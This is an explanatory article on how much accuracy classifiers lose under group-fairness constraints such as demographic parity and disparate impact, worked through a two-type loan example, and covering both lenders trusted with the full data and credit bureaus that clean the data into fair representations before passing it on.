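# The accuracy cost of group fairness: the cost of mistrust and the cost of fair representations

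## Groups, predictions and measures of fairness

In machine learning, group fairness is the requirement that an automated decision rule treat two groups of people alike, in the sense that some statistic of its decisions is equal for both. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes, and the decisions include whether to grant a loan, offer an interview or impose a longer sentence. The rule is a classifier, a function that takes data on a person and returns one of two answers. A classifier that has to meet a fairness requirement often predicts less accurately than one that does not, and theoretical work now describes how large that loss must be.

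The loss can arise even when prediction is perfect. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 62 in group 1 and 48 in group 0 would repay it. A lender that can foresee exactly who will repay approves only those people and makes no mistakes. Now a regulator requires it to approve both groups at the same rate. If it approves 62 in each group, 14 loans in group 0 go to people who will default. If it approves 48 in each, it turns away 14 people in group 1 who would have repaid. If it approves 55 in each, it makes seven mistakes of each kind, which is still 14 in total. Approving more than 62 or fewer than 48 in each group leads to more mistakes. The mistakes arise because the lender must approve both groups at the same rate even though they repay at different rates.

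Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, treat this as a serious objection to equal approval rates, since a predictor that reproduces exactly what happens can hardly be discriminatory. That is persuasive if one takes the outcomes at face value. But McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, notes that long-standing disadvantage may have produced the difference in outcomes, and decisions that follow the outcomes faithfully may then entrench that disadvantage. The mathematics does not settle this dispute, but it can show how much accuracy is lost by requiring equal treatment. Calculating that loss requires a few definitions.

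### An example population

The target, Y, is the outcome the classifier has to predict, here 1 if a person would repay and 0 if not. The group, S, also 0 or 1, is the membership that decisions should not depend on. The input, X, is the data the classifier receives about the person. The overall rates of Y = 1 and S = 1 are π_Y and π_S. For a person with input x, η_Y(x) is the probability that Y = 1 and η_S(x) is the probability that S = 1. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1, so the base rates in the lender's case are 0.62 and 0.48.

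A population with only two types of people can have those base rates. Half are type 1 and half are type 2, and X contains only the type, which could represent a strong or weak credit record, or one of two neighbourhoods. The target is 1 for 90% of type 1 and 20% of type 2, so η_Y is 0.9 and 0.2. Group 1 makes up 60% of type 1 and 40% of type 2, so η_S is 0.6 and 0.4. Given type, the target does not depend on group, so a type 1 person is equally likely to repay whether they are in group 0 or group 1. The numbers for a population of 1,000 are as follows.

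| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 300 people, 270 repay | 200 people, 180 repay |
| Type 2 | 200 people, 40 repay | 300 people, 60 repay |
| Both types | 500 people, 310 repay | 500 people, 240 repay |

Group 1's base rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and group 0's is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The two groups are the same size, so π_S is 0.5 and π_Y is 0.55, halfway between the base rates. The base rates differ by 0.14 only because group 1 has more people of type 1.

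The error rate of a classifier is the probability that its decision, written Ŷ, differs from Y. Approving a person with input x is a mistake with probability 1 − η_Y(x), and refusing is a mistake with probability η_Y(x), so the rule with the lowest possible error rate is to approve whenever η_Y(x) is at least one half. This rule, which uses the true probabilities, is called the Bayes-optimal classifier. (If one kind of mistake matters more than the other, the cut-off moves away from one half.) In the example it approves every type 1 person and refuses every type 2 person. It is wrong about the 10% of type 1 who default and the 20% of type 2 who would have repaid, so its error rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, the lowest possible for a lender who knows only the type.

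That derivation does not use group membership. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes that the unconstrained Bayes-optimal classifier may violate fairness constraints. The size of the violation depends on the constraint.

### Four ways to compare the groups

The simplest comparison between the two groups is the parity gap, the difference between the rates at which they receive positive decisions. The Bayes-optimal classifier approves 300 of the 500 people in group 1 and 200 of the 500 in group 0, so its parity gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means a gap of zero. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, call the gap the mean difference score, while McNamara uses "statistical parity" for the gap itself.

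The disparate impact measure is the ratio of the same two rates, with group 0's rate as the numerator, which gives 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. A value of 1 means equal treatment. The ratio and the difference can give quite different impressions when both rates are low. Approval rates of 3% and 6% differ by only 0.03, but their ratio is 0.5.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares people with the same outcome. It requires equal true positive rates (the share approved among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among those who would default). In the example, both rates are higher for group 1. The true positive rates are 270/310 = 0.87 for group 1 and 180/240 = 0.75 for group 0, and the false positive rates are 30/190 = 0.16 for group 1 and 20/260 = 0.08 for group 0. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive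 rates.

Accuracy parity requires equal error rates across groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, treat it as an alternative to demographic parity because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. The Bayes-optimal classifier misclassifies 70 of the 500 people in group 1 and 80 of the 500 in group 0, so its error rates are 0.14 and 0.16. It nearly satisfies accuracy parity but is far from satisfying demographic parity.

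A rule can also be fair by one measure and unfair by another. The table below compares the Bayes-optimal rule with two extremes: a perfect predictor, which would need more information than the type, and a lender who approves everyone. Each pair gives the value for group 1, then group 0.

| | Approve type 1 only | Perfect predictor | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.62, 0.48 | 1, 1 |
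| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Disparate impact | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1 |
| True positive rates | 0.87, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| False positive rates | 0.16, 0.08 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Error rates | 0.14, 0.16 | 0, 0 | 0.38, 0.52 |

The perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds and accuracy parity but not demographic parity. Approving everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds but not accuracy parity, and is useless to the lender.

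Another weakness of demographic parity is that it constrains what share of each group is approved, but not which people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with several cases. A lender could approve the best risks in one group and the same share of the other group at random, and the gap would be zero. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice, because the lender has little data on one of the groups. Measures that condition on the outcome avoid this problem, but they inherit any flaws in the outcome data. If past discrimination has shaped the records of who succeeded, equal error rates against those records are not obviously fair. This is partly why demographic parity is still a standard subject of study despite its faults.

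Disparate impact is also a legal term, which goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In that case, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose hiring relied on intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Neither requirement referred to race, but both correlated strongly with it. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the doctrine into a ratio with a threshold of 0.8. The threshold comes from an employment guideline, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), which says that federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, even the perfect predictor in the table, at 0.77, would generally count as showing adverse impact. A low ratio doesn't settle a legal case, though. Feldman and colleagues point out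 that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula and that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity.

The doctrine's standing in American lending is now in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, issued a rule that removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) gave the effective date as 90 days after publication. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them.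 The court's decision may affect whether lenders have a legal reason to care about the ratio, though it won't change what the ratio means.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Keeping the group out of the data does not guarantee parity. In the example, the lender's classifier receives only the type, yet the parity gap is still 0.20 because the type carries information about the group. Someone who guesses "group 1" for every type 1 person and "group 0" for every type 2 person will be right 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

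Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. In their example, deleting a man's stated sexual preference from his social network profile does little to hide it, because one informal study found that it could be predicted from the stated preferences of his male friends. The best-known case in lending is redlining, the practice of denying or limiting financial services in certain neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or are people of colour. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) cites redlining as the classic instance of a proxy, a variable that stands in for group membership. Unlike a redlining bank, which uses the address because of who lives there, the lender in the example uses the type because it predicts repayment, but its approval rates are still unequal.

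Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to work out what would happen if a lender applied one profit-maximizing cut-off to everybody, regardless of race. The lender kept 99.3% of the profit it could have made with a separate cut-off for each race, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted still found it significantly harder to qualify than others did.

The measures above cannot distinguish a proxy for group membership from a genuine predictor of the target, because they depend only on how often each combination of group, target and decision occurs. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show this. In one, the best score uses a feature that is merely a marker of group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, the best score is something like income, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment.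 Most people would judge the two scenarios differently, but the joint statistics of group, target and score are identical, so any test that uses only those statistics must give the same result for both.

### Group-aware and group-blind classifiers

When deleting the column does not remove the gap, a lender's other options depend on whether it may use an applicant's group when it decides. A group-aware classifier takes both X and S as inputs, while a group-blind classifier takes only X. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), which uses the terms attribute-aware and attribute-blind, lets the designer use group labels during training in both settings. A group-blind lender may therefore know that type 1 applicants come disproportionately from group 1, and may adjust its rule for that reason, without learning any particular applicant's group.

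The distinction makes no difference in the example population when accuracy is the only aim. Repayment does not depend on group once the type is known, so a lender who receives S makes the same decisions as before and has the same error rate of 0.15. The distinction matters once the lender has to close the gap. A group-aware lender can approve some extra type 2 applicants from group 0 and leave all other decisions unchanged. A group-blind lender has to apply the same rule to all type 2 applicants, so it can narrow the gap only by treating the two types more alike, which means giving up some of the information that made its predictions good.

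The law may forbid a decision-maker to use group membership directly. Doing so can amount to disparate treatment, the legal term for intended or direct discrimination, and Feldman and colleagues base their analysis on a decision-maker under such a ban. The CFPB's 2026 rule also bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define eligibility for special purpose credit programs, which Rouzer describes as a means of addressing documented disparities.

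Both kinds of classifier assume a decision-maker who wants to be fair or can be made to be. A bank that cares only about repayment has no reason to narrow the gap, and if it holds the original data, it can reconstruct much of what a regulator would like it to ignore. Another party can clean the data first, so that the bank can infer little about a person's group from what it receives. This protects against a bank with bad intentions, but it also restricts one with good intentions. We therefore need to work out how much accuracy a trusted decision-maker has to give up to be fair, and how much more is lost when fairness is enforced by hiding information.

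## The accuracy a trusted decision-maker gives up for fairness

Suppose a regulator trusts the lender with the original data, lets it use group labels to design its rule, and asks only that the parity gap stay within some limit. The lender will look for the most accurate rule that meets the limit, and its loss is the accuracy it gives up compared with the rule it would have chosen freely. Menon and Williamson worked out both the rule and the loss in their 2017 preprint. In the published version, *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), they ask how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness and what form the best one takes.

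The analysis assumes that the lender knows η_Y and η_S exactly. The loss is therefore a property of the population and of the inputs the lender receives, and a better training method cannot remove it.

### Cost-sensitive risk

Lenders rarely regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A default may cost several times as much as a missed good customer. Cost-sensitive risk allows for this by giving false positives a weight c_Y, between 0 and 1, and false negatives a weight 1 − c_Y:

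R_Y = π_Y (1 − c_Y) × (false negative rate) + (1 − π_Y) c_Y × (false positive rate)

Approving a person with input x has an expected loss of c_Y(1 − η_Y(x)), because the person defaults with probability 1 − η_Y(x). Refusing them has an expected loss of (1 − c_Y)η_Y(x). The first loss minus the second is c_Y − η_Y(x), so approval is better when η_Y(x) is at least c_Y. If a default is four times as bad as a missed good customer, c_Y is 0.8, and the lender should approve only people who are at least 80% likely to repay.

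The same subtraction gives a formula for the risk of any rule. Let h(x) be the probability that the lender approves a person with input x, which allows for rules that sometimes decide at random. Refusing everyone has a risk of (1 − c_Y)π_Y, and each approval changes that by c_Y − η_Y(x), so

R_Y(h) = (1 − c_Y)π_Y + E[(c_Y − η_Y(X)) h(X)]

where E is the average over the whole population. When c_Y is 1/2, R_Y is exactly half the error rate. The Bayes-optimal classifier in the example population has an error rate of 0.15 and a risk of 0.075.

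### Turning a fairness limit into a risk

Menon and Williamson's next step is to treat each approval as a guess that the person belongs to group 1, and each refusal as a guess that they belong to group 0. These guesses have a cost-sensitive risk too:

R_S = π_S (1 − c_S) × (share of group 1 refused) + (1 − π_S) c_S × (share of group 0 approved)

If R_S is low, the lender's decisions predict people's group well, which a fairness requirement is meant to prevent. The lender therefore wants a low R_Y and a high R_S.

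The parity gap, group 1's approval rate minus group 0's, equals 1 minus the two shares in the formula for R_S. If c_S equals π_S, both shares have the same weight, π_S(1 − π_S), and

R_S = π_S (1 − π_S) × (1 − parity gap)

A gap of at most 0.10 is then the same condition as R_S of at least 0.9 × π_S(1 − π_S). In the example population, where the groups are equal in size, c_S is 1/2 and R_S is (1 − gap)/4. (The 2017 preprint prints the corresponding inequality with its sign reversed, although the equation it follows from is correct.)

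A limit on disparate impact also becomes a limit on R_S, but the weight changes. Suppose the ratio of group 0's approval rate to group 1's must be at least τ. Then the share of group 0 approved must be at least τ × (1 − share of group 1 refused), which rearranges to

τ × (share of group 1 refused) + (share of group 0 approved) ≥ τ

The left side is a weighted sum of the same two shares, so it is a cost-sensitive risk up to a scaling factor. For groups of equal size, the four-fifths threshold of τ = 0.8 corresponds to c_S = 5/9. The Bayes-optimal classifier refuses 40% of group 1 and approves 40% of group 0, so the left side is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.72, which is less than 0.8.

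This translation is weaker than the one for the gap. The gap is a rescaled version of R_S, whereas the ratio and a particular R_S only cross their thresholds at the same point. A lender that wants to try several thresholds for the ratio therefore has to change c_S each time.

### The optimal rule

With both aims expressed as risks, the lender can combine them. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, write Menon and Williamson's combined risk as

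R_Y − λR_S

where the fairness weight λ sets how much the lender values hiding the group relative to predicting the target. Lower is better.

Finding the best rule takes one more subtraction. Approving a person with input x, rather than refusing them, changes R_Y by c_Y − η_Y(x) and R_S by c_S − η_S(x). The combined risk therefore changes by (c_Y − η_Y(x)) − λ(c_S − η_S(x)), and the lender should approve whenever this is zero or negative, that is, whenever

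η_Y(x) − c_Y ≥ λ(η_S(x) − c_S)

With λ = 0, the cut-off is the ordinary c_Y. With a positive λ, it becomes c_Y + λ(η_S(x) − c_S), which is higher for people whose data suggest group 1 and lower for people whose data suggest group 0. In the example with both weights at 1/2 and λ = 2, a type 1 applicant needs a repayment probability of 0.7 and a type 2 applicant needs 0.3. Their repayment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so neither decision changes yet.

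A group-blind lender that applies this rule has to estimate from the applicant's data how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. Because the cut-off depends on this estimate, a type 1 applicant from group 0 faces the same raised cut-off as a type 1 applicant from group 1. If the lender is group-aware, η_S is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one fixed cut-off for each group.

Menon and Williamson derive a similar rule for equal opportunity. It replaces η_S(x) with the probability that a person with input x who would repay belongs to group 1, and the correction multiplies η_Y(x) instead of shifting the cut-off.

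The formula also suggests a simple way to build a fair classifier. The lender estimates η_Y and η_S separately, for example by logistic regression, and combines the estimates. It can change λ without retraining either model. Menon and Williamson tried this on a German credit dataset, with age above 25 as the group, and found it generally competitive with an existing method that builds the constraint into training. On 10,000 synthetic data points, it did slightly worse than that method at high levels of fairness. They suspected that logistic regression fit the true probabilities poorly, and when they gave both methods squared terms as inputs, theirs did slightly better. The rule is optimal given the true probabilities, so a lender with poor estimates can lose more accuracy than the theory predicts.

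### Closing the gap in the example population

A group-blind lender in the example chooses only what share of type 1 and what share of type 2 to approve. Group 1 makes up 60% of type 1 and 40% of type 2, so the parity gap is 0.2 times the difference between those shares. To close the gap, the lender must approve the same share of both types, which means it can't use type, its only information about applicants. Since 55% of people repay, its most accurate option is then to approve everyone, which raises its error rate from 0.15 to 0.45.

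If the regulator allows some gap, the lender keeps approving all of type 1 and approves part of type 2 at random. Suppose it approves 50 of the 500 type 2 people in a population of 1,000. Of these, 40 will default and 10 will repay, so the lender makes 40 new mistakes and avoids 10 old ones, which raises the error rate by 3 percentage points. Thirty of the 50 are from group 0 and 20 are from group 1, so group 0's approval rate rises by 6 points, group 1's rises by 4, and the gap narrows by 2. Each point by which the gap narrows therefore adds 1.5 points to the error rate, and this ratio stays the same as the gap falls from 0.20 to zero.

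Meeting the four-fifths threshold reduces accuracy less than exact parity does. The lender has to approve two-sevenths of type 2. The approval rates are then 0.71 for group 1 and 0.57 for group 0, and the error rate is 0.24.

A group-aware lender gives up much less accuracy because it can approve extra people from group 0 alone. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* shows that such a lender can reach every optimal trade-off, including exact parity, with a penalty per unit of gap no larger than the bigger group's share of the population. If the two groups are equal in size, the lender never has to add more than half a point of error to close the gap by one point.

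The same answer for the group-blind lender also follows from the optimal rule. The lender approves type 1 applicants when 0.4 ≥ 0.1λ, or λ is at most 4, and type 2 applicants when −0.3 ≥ −0.1λ, or λ is at least 3. The table shows the combined risk of three rules at three values of λ, with both weights at 1/2.

| | Approve type 1 only | Approve everyone | Approve type 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
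| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| R_Y | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| R_S | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Combined risk, λ = 2 | **−0.325** | −0.275 | −0.175 |
| Combined risk, λ = 3.5 | −0.625 | **−0.650** | −0.625 |
| Combined risk, λ = 5 | −0.925 | −1.025 | **−1.075** |

A penalty below 3 changes nothing. Between 3 and 4, the lender approves everyone and reaches parity. Above 4, it refuses the people most likely to repay and approves the people least likely to. As a result, group 0 now has the higher approval rate, and the error rate is 0.85.

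No regulator would want that last result, which arises because the combined risk depends on the sign of the gap. R_S keeps rising as the gap falls below zero, because a decision that points to the wrong group is a worse guess of the group than one that points to neither. The penalty therefore rewards the lender for making the gap negative. Anyone could recover the group from those decisions by reversing them. Menon and Williamson call such a decision rule an anti-classifier.

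Their remedy is to require that both the classifier and its reverse predict group membership poorly, which bounds R_S from below and above. In the example, a gap of at most δ in either direction keeps R_S between (1 − δ)/4 and (1 + δ)/4. Each bound has its own penalty, and λ is the difference between the two penalties. λ is positive when the unconstrained rule favours group 1 and negative when the rule favours group 0. If the group labels in the example were swapped, the lender would reach parity for λ between −4 and −3.

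Choosing λ is still awkward. Every gap strictly between 0 and 0.20 corresponds to λ = 3, where approving and refusing type 2 are equally good, so the combined risk does not determine what share to approve. The lender has to work out that share from the limit on the gap. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, start from the two-sided limit instead. They prove that the gap never increases as the penalty rises and that the error never decreases as the penalty moves away from zero in either direction. The lender should therefore use the smallest penalty that meets the limit, which it can find with a one-dimensional search. When many people are exactly at the cut-off, as they are with only two types, the optimal rule must also approve the right share of them at random.

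### Why some populations pay more than others

The size of the loss depends on whose decisions change. Without a fairness limit, the lender approves everyone with η_Y above c_Y. Changing the decision for a person with input x, in either direction, raises R_Y by |η_Y(x) − c_Y|. If the fair rule is deterministic, then

cost of fairness = E[ |η_Y(X) − c_Y| for people whose decision changes, and 0 for everyone else ]

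The accuracy cost is the share of people whose decision changes multiplied by their average distance from the cut-off. At exact parity in the example, the decision changes for type 2, who are half the population and 0.3 from the cut-off. Cost-sensitive risk therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. This is equivalent to a 0.30 rise in the error rate, which matches the rise from 0.15 to 0.45.

Changing a decision loses little accuracy for people near the cut-off, because the lender's original decision was barely better than a coin toss. But the change only helps fairness if it makes the decisions less informative about the group. To balance accuracy and fairness, the optimal rule with a positive λ changes a person's decision when η_Y(x) − c_Y and η_S(x) − c_S have the same sign and λ exceeds the ratio of the first to the second. That ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for type 2 and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for type 1, which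 explains the two thresholds for λ. People have low ratios when their data predict their group well and repayment poorly.

This is what Menon and Williamson mean when they relate the loss of accuracy to the alignment between the two probabilities. If the people most likely to repay are also the people most likely to be in group 1, almost any useful decision reveals the group. If η_S is the same for everyone, the decisions reveal nothing about the group, and parity does not reduce accuracy. In between, a fairness requirement reduces accuracy only if the unconstrained rule does not already meet it. In the example, a limit of 0.20 or more on the gap would not reduce the lender's accuracy.

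They illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone above 0 has Y = 1, and everyone above some point t is in group 1. When t is 0, the target and the group coincide, so perfectly accurate decisions reveal everyone's group. When t is 0.5, inferring group from the same decisions gives the wrong answer for the quarter of people between 0 and 0.5, so the lender can satisfy a stricter fairness requirement before it loses any accuracy. Beyond that point the loss grows linearly, because each changed decision loses the same amount of accuracy. If η_Y instead rises smoothly from low to high, the loss grows slowly at first and then faster, because the lender can start with people near the cut-off, whose decisions it can change with little loss of accuracy.

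The accelerating pattern is quite general. Menon and Williamson prove that the trade-off curve is convex when both measures are cost-sensitive risks, and Zeng and colleagues prove the same for a broad class of measures that includes the parity gap. Each further reduction of the same size in the gap therefore gives up at least as much accuracy as the one before. The proof does not cover the disparate impact ratio.

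Alignment is a less reliable guide to how much accuracy is lost under exact parity. Suppose group 1 made up 51% of type 1 and 49% of type 2, instead of 60% and 40%. The type would then reveal almost nothing about the group, and the Bayes-optimal classifier would have a gap of only 0.02. To remove that gap, a group-blind lender would still have to treat the two types identically, so its error rate would still rise to 0.45, an increase of 15 points of error per point of gap removed. With a tolerance of 0.02, it would lose no accuracy. The two-type population makes this problem unusually severe, because a lender with richer data could offset a small disparity in one place with a small change in another. Even so, the example is a reason to be wary of requiring a gap of exactly zero from a group-blind classifier.

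Switching to equal opportunity would not help this lender either. In the original example, 87% of the people who would repay in group 1 are type 1, compared with 75% in group 0. Because these shares differ, the two groups' true positive rates are equal only if the lender approves the same share of both types. The best such rule is again to approve everyone, with an error rate of 0.45.

### Ways of stating the loss

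Menon and Williamson measure the loss as an excess risk, which is the risk of the best fair classifier minus the risk of the best unconstrained one. Both classifiers use the same inputs, so the mistakes that any lender would make with those inputs cancel out. Other researchers use different baselines, so their figures for the same population can differ greatly.

Total error is the fair classifier's error rate. Its baseline is a perfect classifier, which may not be possible with the available data. In the example, exact parity gives a total error of 0.45, a third of which would remain without any fairness requirement.

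Zhao and Gordon use joint error, which is the sum of the two groups' error rates. It also has a perfect classifier as its baseline, but it ignores the sizes of the groups. If the majority group makes up 90% of the population, a classifier that is wrong about 5% of the majority and 50% of the minority has a total error of only 0.095 but a joint error of 0.55. Zhao and Gordon point out that total error can hide a large error in a small group. Joint error can be as high as 2, so it shouldn't be read as a percentage of people.

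A fourth approach is to express the loss as a share of what the lender could have earned. If the lender gains 1 for each loan that is repaid and loses 1 for each default, the Bayes-optimal classifier earns an average of 0.40 per applicant. Approving everyone earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so parity reduces the profit by three-quarters.

| | Baseline | Without a fairness limit | At exact parity, group-blind |
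|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error | Best unconstrained classifier | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total error | No mistakes | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Joint error | No mistakes in either group | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Share of profit lost | Profit of the best unconstrained classifier | 0 | 0.75 |

The last figure depends heavily on what counts as zero. Accuracy falls by only 35%, from 0.85 to 0.55. Profit falls by a larger percentage because a lender that refuses everyone earns nothing but still classifies 45% of applicants correctly.

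Experimental work usually compares trained models instead of theoretical optima. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) defines accuracy cost as baseline accuracy minus constrained accuracy. This resembles excess risk, but if the trained baseline is poor, the measured cost may be too low, or even negative, without contradicting the theory.

Measuring from the best fair classifier instead shows how well a method has learned to be both fair and accurate. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) explains that the ordinary excess risk is unsuitable here because an unfair classifier can be more accurate than the best fair one, which makes its excess risk negative. The Bayes-optimal classifier in the example would score −0.30. The paper replaces this measure with a "fairness-aware excess risk" designed for comparisons under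 a fairness limit. It measures only a shortfall in learning, so a classifier with no shortfall may still have given up a lot of accuracy for parity.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use the share of utility lost, but take the worst case over all possible populations:

price of fairness = maximum over populations of (1 − best fair utility / best unconstrained utility)

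A price of 0 means that fairness never reduces utility, and a price near 1 means that in some population it removes almost all the utility. Their lender is group-aware and selects people by a score that rises if they succeed and falls if they fail. Unlike demographic parity, their fairness condition requires the two groups' average scores after the decisions to be within α of each other. They prove that the price approaches 1 as α approaches 0.

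Their first proof uses two groups whose scores do not overlap at all. They also construct populations in which the two groups' scores are as similar as one likes and the price is still close to 1, at least if the lender never selects people who are likely both to lose it money and to see their scores fall. These worst cases rule out any general guarantee that the loss from fairness will be small, but a particular lender would need to know its actual population to predict its own loss. The result also depends on the lender making only one round of decisions. Jabbari and Wang prove that, over many rounds, simple policies of investing in people whose scores are likely to improve can keep the price low.

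## Cleaning the data when the decision-maker is not trusted

A bank that cares only about repayment has no reason to use Menon and Williamson's rule. A regulator might be able to inspect the bank's decisions and fine it, but this is harder if many organizations use the same data for purposes that nobody can foresee. The alternative is to clean the data first. This produces a fair representation, which is a version of the data transformed so that group membership is hard to infer.

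### Producer, user and regulator

McNamara and colleagues divide the work among three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, holds the original data X and the group labels S. It chooses a representation function f and passes on only the cleaned data, Z = f(X). A data user, such as a bank, learns to predict the target from Z and makes the decisions. A data regulator, such as a government authority, oversees fairness. For each new loan applicant, the bureau applies f to the applicant's data and sends the bank the result, so the bank never sees X.

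The bureau gives the regulator an upper limit on how unfair any decision made from Z can be, and it tells the bank how much accuracy it might lose. It does not change the bank's repayment records, because they are often confidential and a bank would have little reason to predict altered outcomes. McNamara and colleagues think dividing the roles this way makes decisions more transparent even if all three parties belong to one organization.

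The bureau does not need to know the bank's motives. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) distinguish an indifferent user, who wants accurate predictions and ignores fairness, from an adversarial user, who tries to discriminate. Any limit on the adversarial user's parity gap also applies to the indifferent user, who could at worst make the same decisions. With the original data in the example population, both users would approve only type 1, because that rule is the most accurate and also has the largest parity gap.

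Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, also consider a fairness-driven user, who wants to be fair and reasonably accurate. Cleaning the data restricts this user too, and the cost of mistrust is how much this worsens the user's best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### The largest gap any user can produce

Let g(z) be the probability that the user approves a person with cleaned data z. The user knows nothing else about the person, so this probability is the same for both groups. By Bayes' rule, group 1's approval rate is E[g(Z) η_S^f(Z)] / π_S and group 0's is E[g(Z)(1 − η_S^f(Z))] / (1 − π_S), where η_S^f(z) is the probability that a person with cleaned data z belongs to group 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives

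parity gap = E[ g(Z) × (η_S^f(Z)/π_S − (1 − η_S^f(Z))/(1 − π_S)) ]

To make the gap as large as possible, an adversary approves everyone for whom the difference between the two fractions is positive and refuses everyone else. The difference is positive when η_S^f(z) is above π_S, so the adversary approves the people whose cleaned data make them likelier than average to be in group 1. Each approval then contributes the first fraction minus the smaller of the two, and each refusal contributes zero, which is also the first fraction minus the smaller of the two. The first fraction averages 1 over the whole population, because η_S^f averages π_S. Therefore

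largest parity gap = 1 − E[ min(η_S^f(Z)/π_S, (1 − η_S^f(Z))/(1 − π_S)) ]

Reversing every decision reverses the sign of the gap, so the most negative gap is the same size as the most positive one. No user of Z can exceed these limits, whatever its methods or computing power, and one user reaches them.

If the bureau in the example passes on the type unchanged, η_S^f is 0.6 or 0.4 and π_S is 0.5. The two fractions are 1.2 and 0.8 for type 1, and 0.8 and 1.2 for type 2. The smaller fraction is 0.8 for both types, so the largest gap is 0.20. If the bureau merges the two types by giving everyone the same value of Z, η_S^f is 0.5, both fractions are 1 and the largest gap is 0. The bank's lowest possible error rate is then 0.45, the same as with exact parity for a group-blind lender.

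Disparate impact has a limit too, but a few people can determine it. If the user approves only people with one particular value z, the ratio of group 0's approval rate to group 1's is

π_S (1 − η_S^f(z)) / ((1 − π_S) η_S^f(z))

Approving people with several values of z produces a weighted average of their ratios, which lies between the lowest and highest of them. The lowest ratio therefore comes from the value of z with the highest η_S^f, and the highest ratio from the value with the lowest η_S^f. With the types unchanged, the ratio can range from 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

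Suppose the bureau merges the types but leaves in a rare detail that applies to ten people out of 1,000, nine of them in group 1. An adversary who approves only those ten approves 1.8% of group 1 and 0.2% of group 0. The gap between these rates is just 0.016, but their ratio is 0.11. To guarantee the four-fifths threshold when the groups are equal in size, the bureau must keep group 1 to at most five-ninths of the people with each value of Z, because a low average imbalance across values still allows cases like this one.

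McNamara and colleagues also give a limit on the gap based on conditional entropy, H(S|Z), which is the average uncertainty about a person's group, in bits, that remains once Z is known:

parity gap ≤ 1 − H_b⁻¹(H(S|Z)) / max(π_S, 1 − π_S)

H_b(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, and H_b⁻¹ gives the probability between 0 and 1/2 that has a given entropy. They suggest this version because the adversary's rule has a sharp cut-off at π_S, which may make the exact limit sensitive to estimation errors. The table shows that the entropy limit can be much looser than the exact one.

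| Cleaned data | Largest parity gap | Entropy limit on the gap | Range of disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types unchanged | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| Types merged, rare detail left in | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.11 to 1.02 |
| Types merged | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of these limits depends on Y, so the same cleaned data can serve a bank predicting repayment and an insurer predicting claims. For equalized odds, a bureau that knows the target can apply the formula for the gap separately to people who would repay and people who would default, but the resulting limits hold only for that target. Lechner and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. If at least one of two different targets for the same population has unequal base rates, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for both targets and also allow perfect prediction of both.

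### How a producer learns to clean data

With only two types, the bureau can see what to merge. But real data may have a hundred columns, and any combination of them may reveal the group, so the bureau has to learn f from examples.

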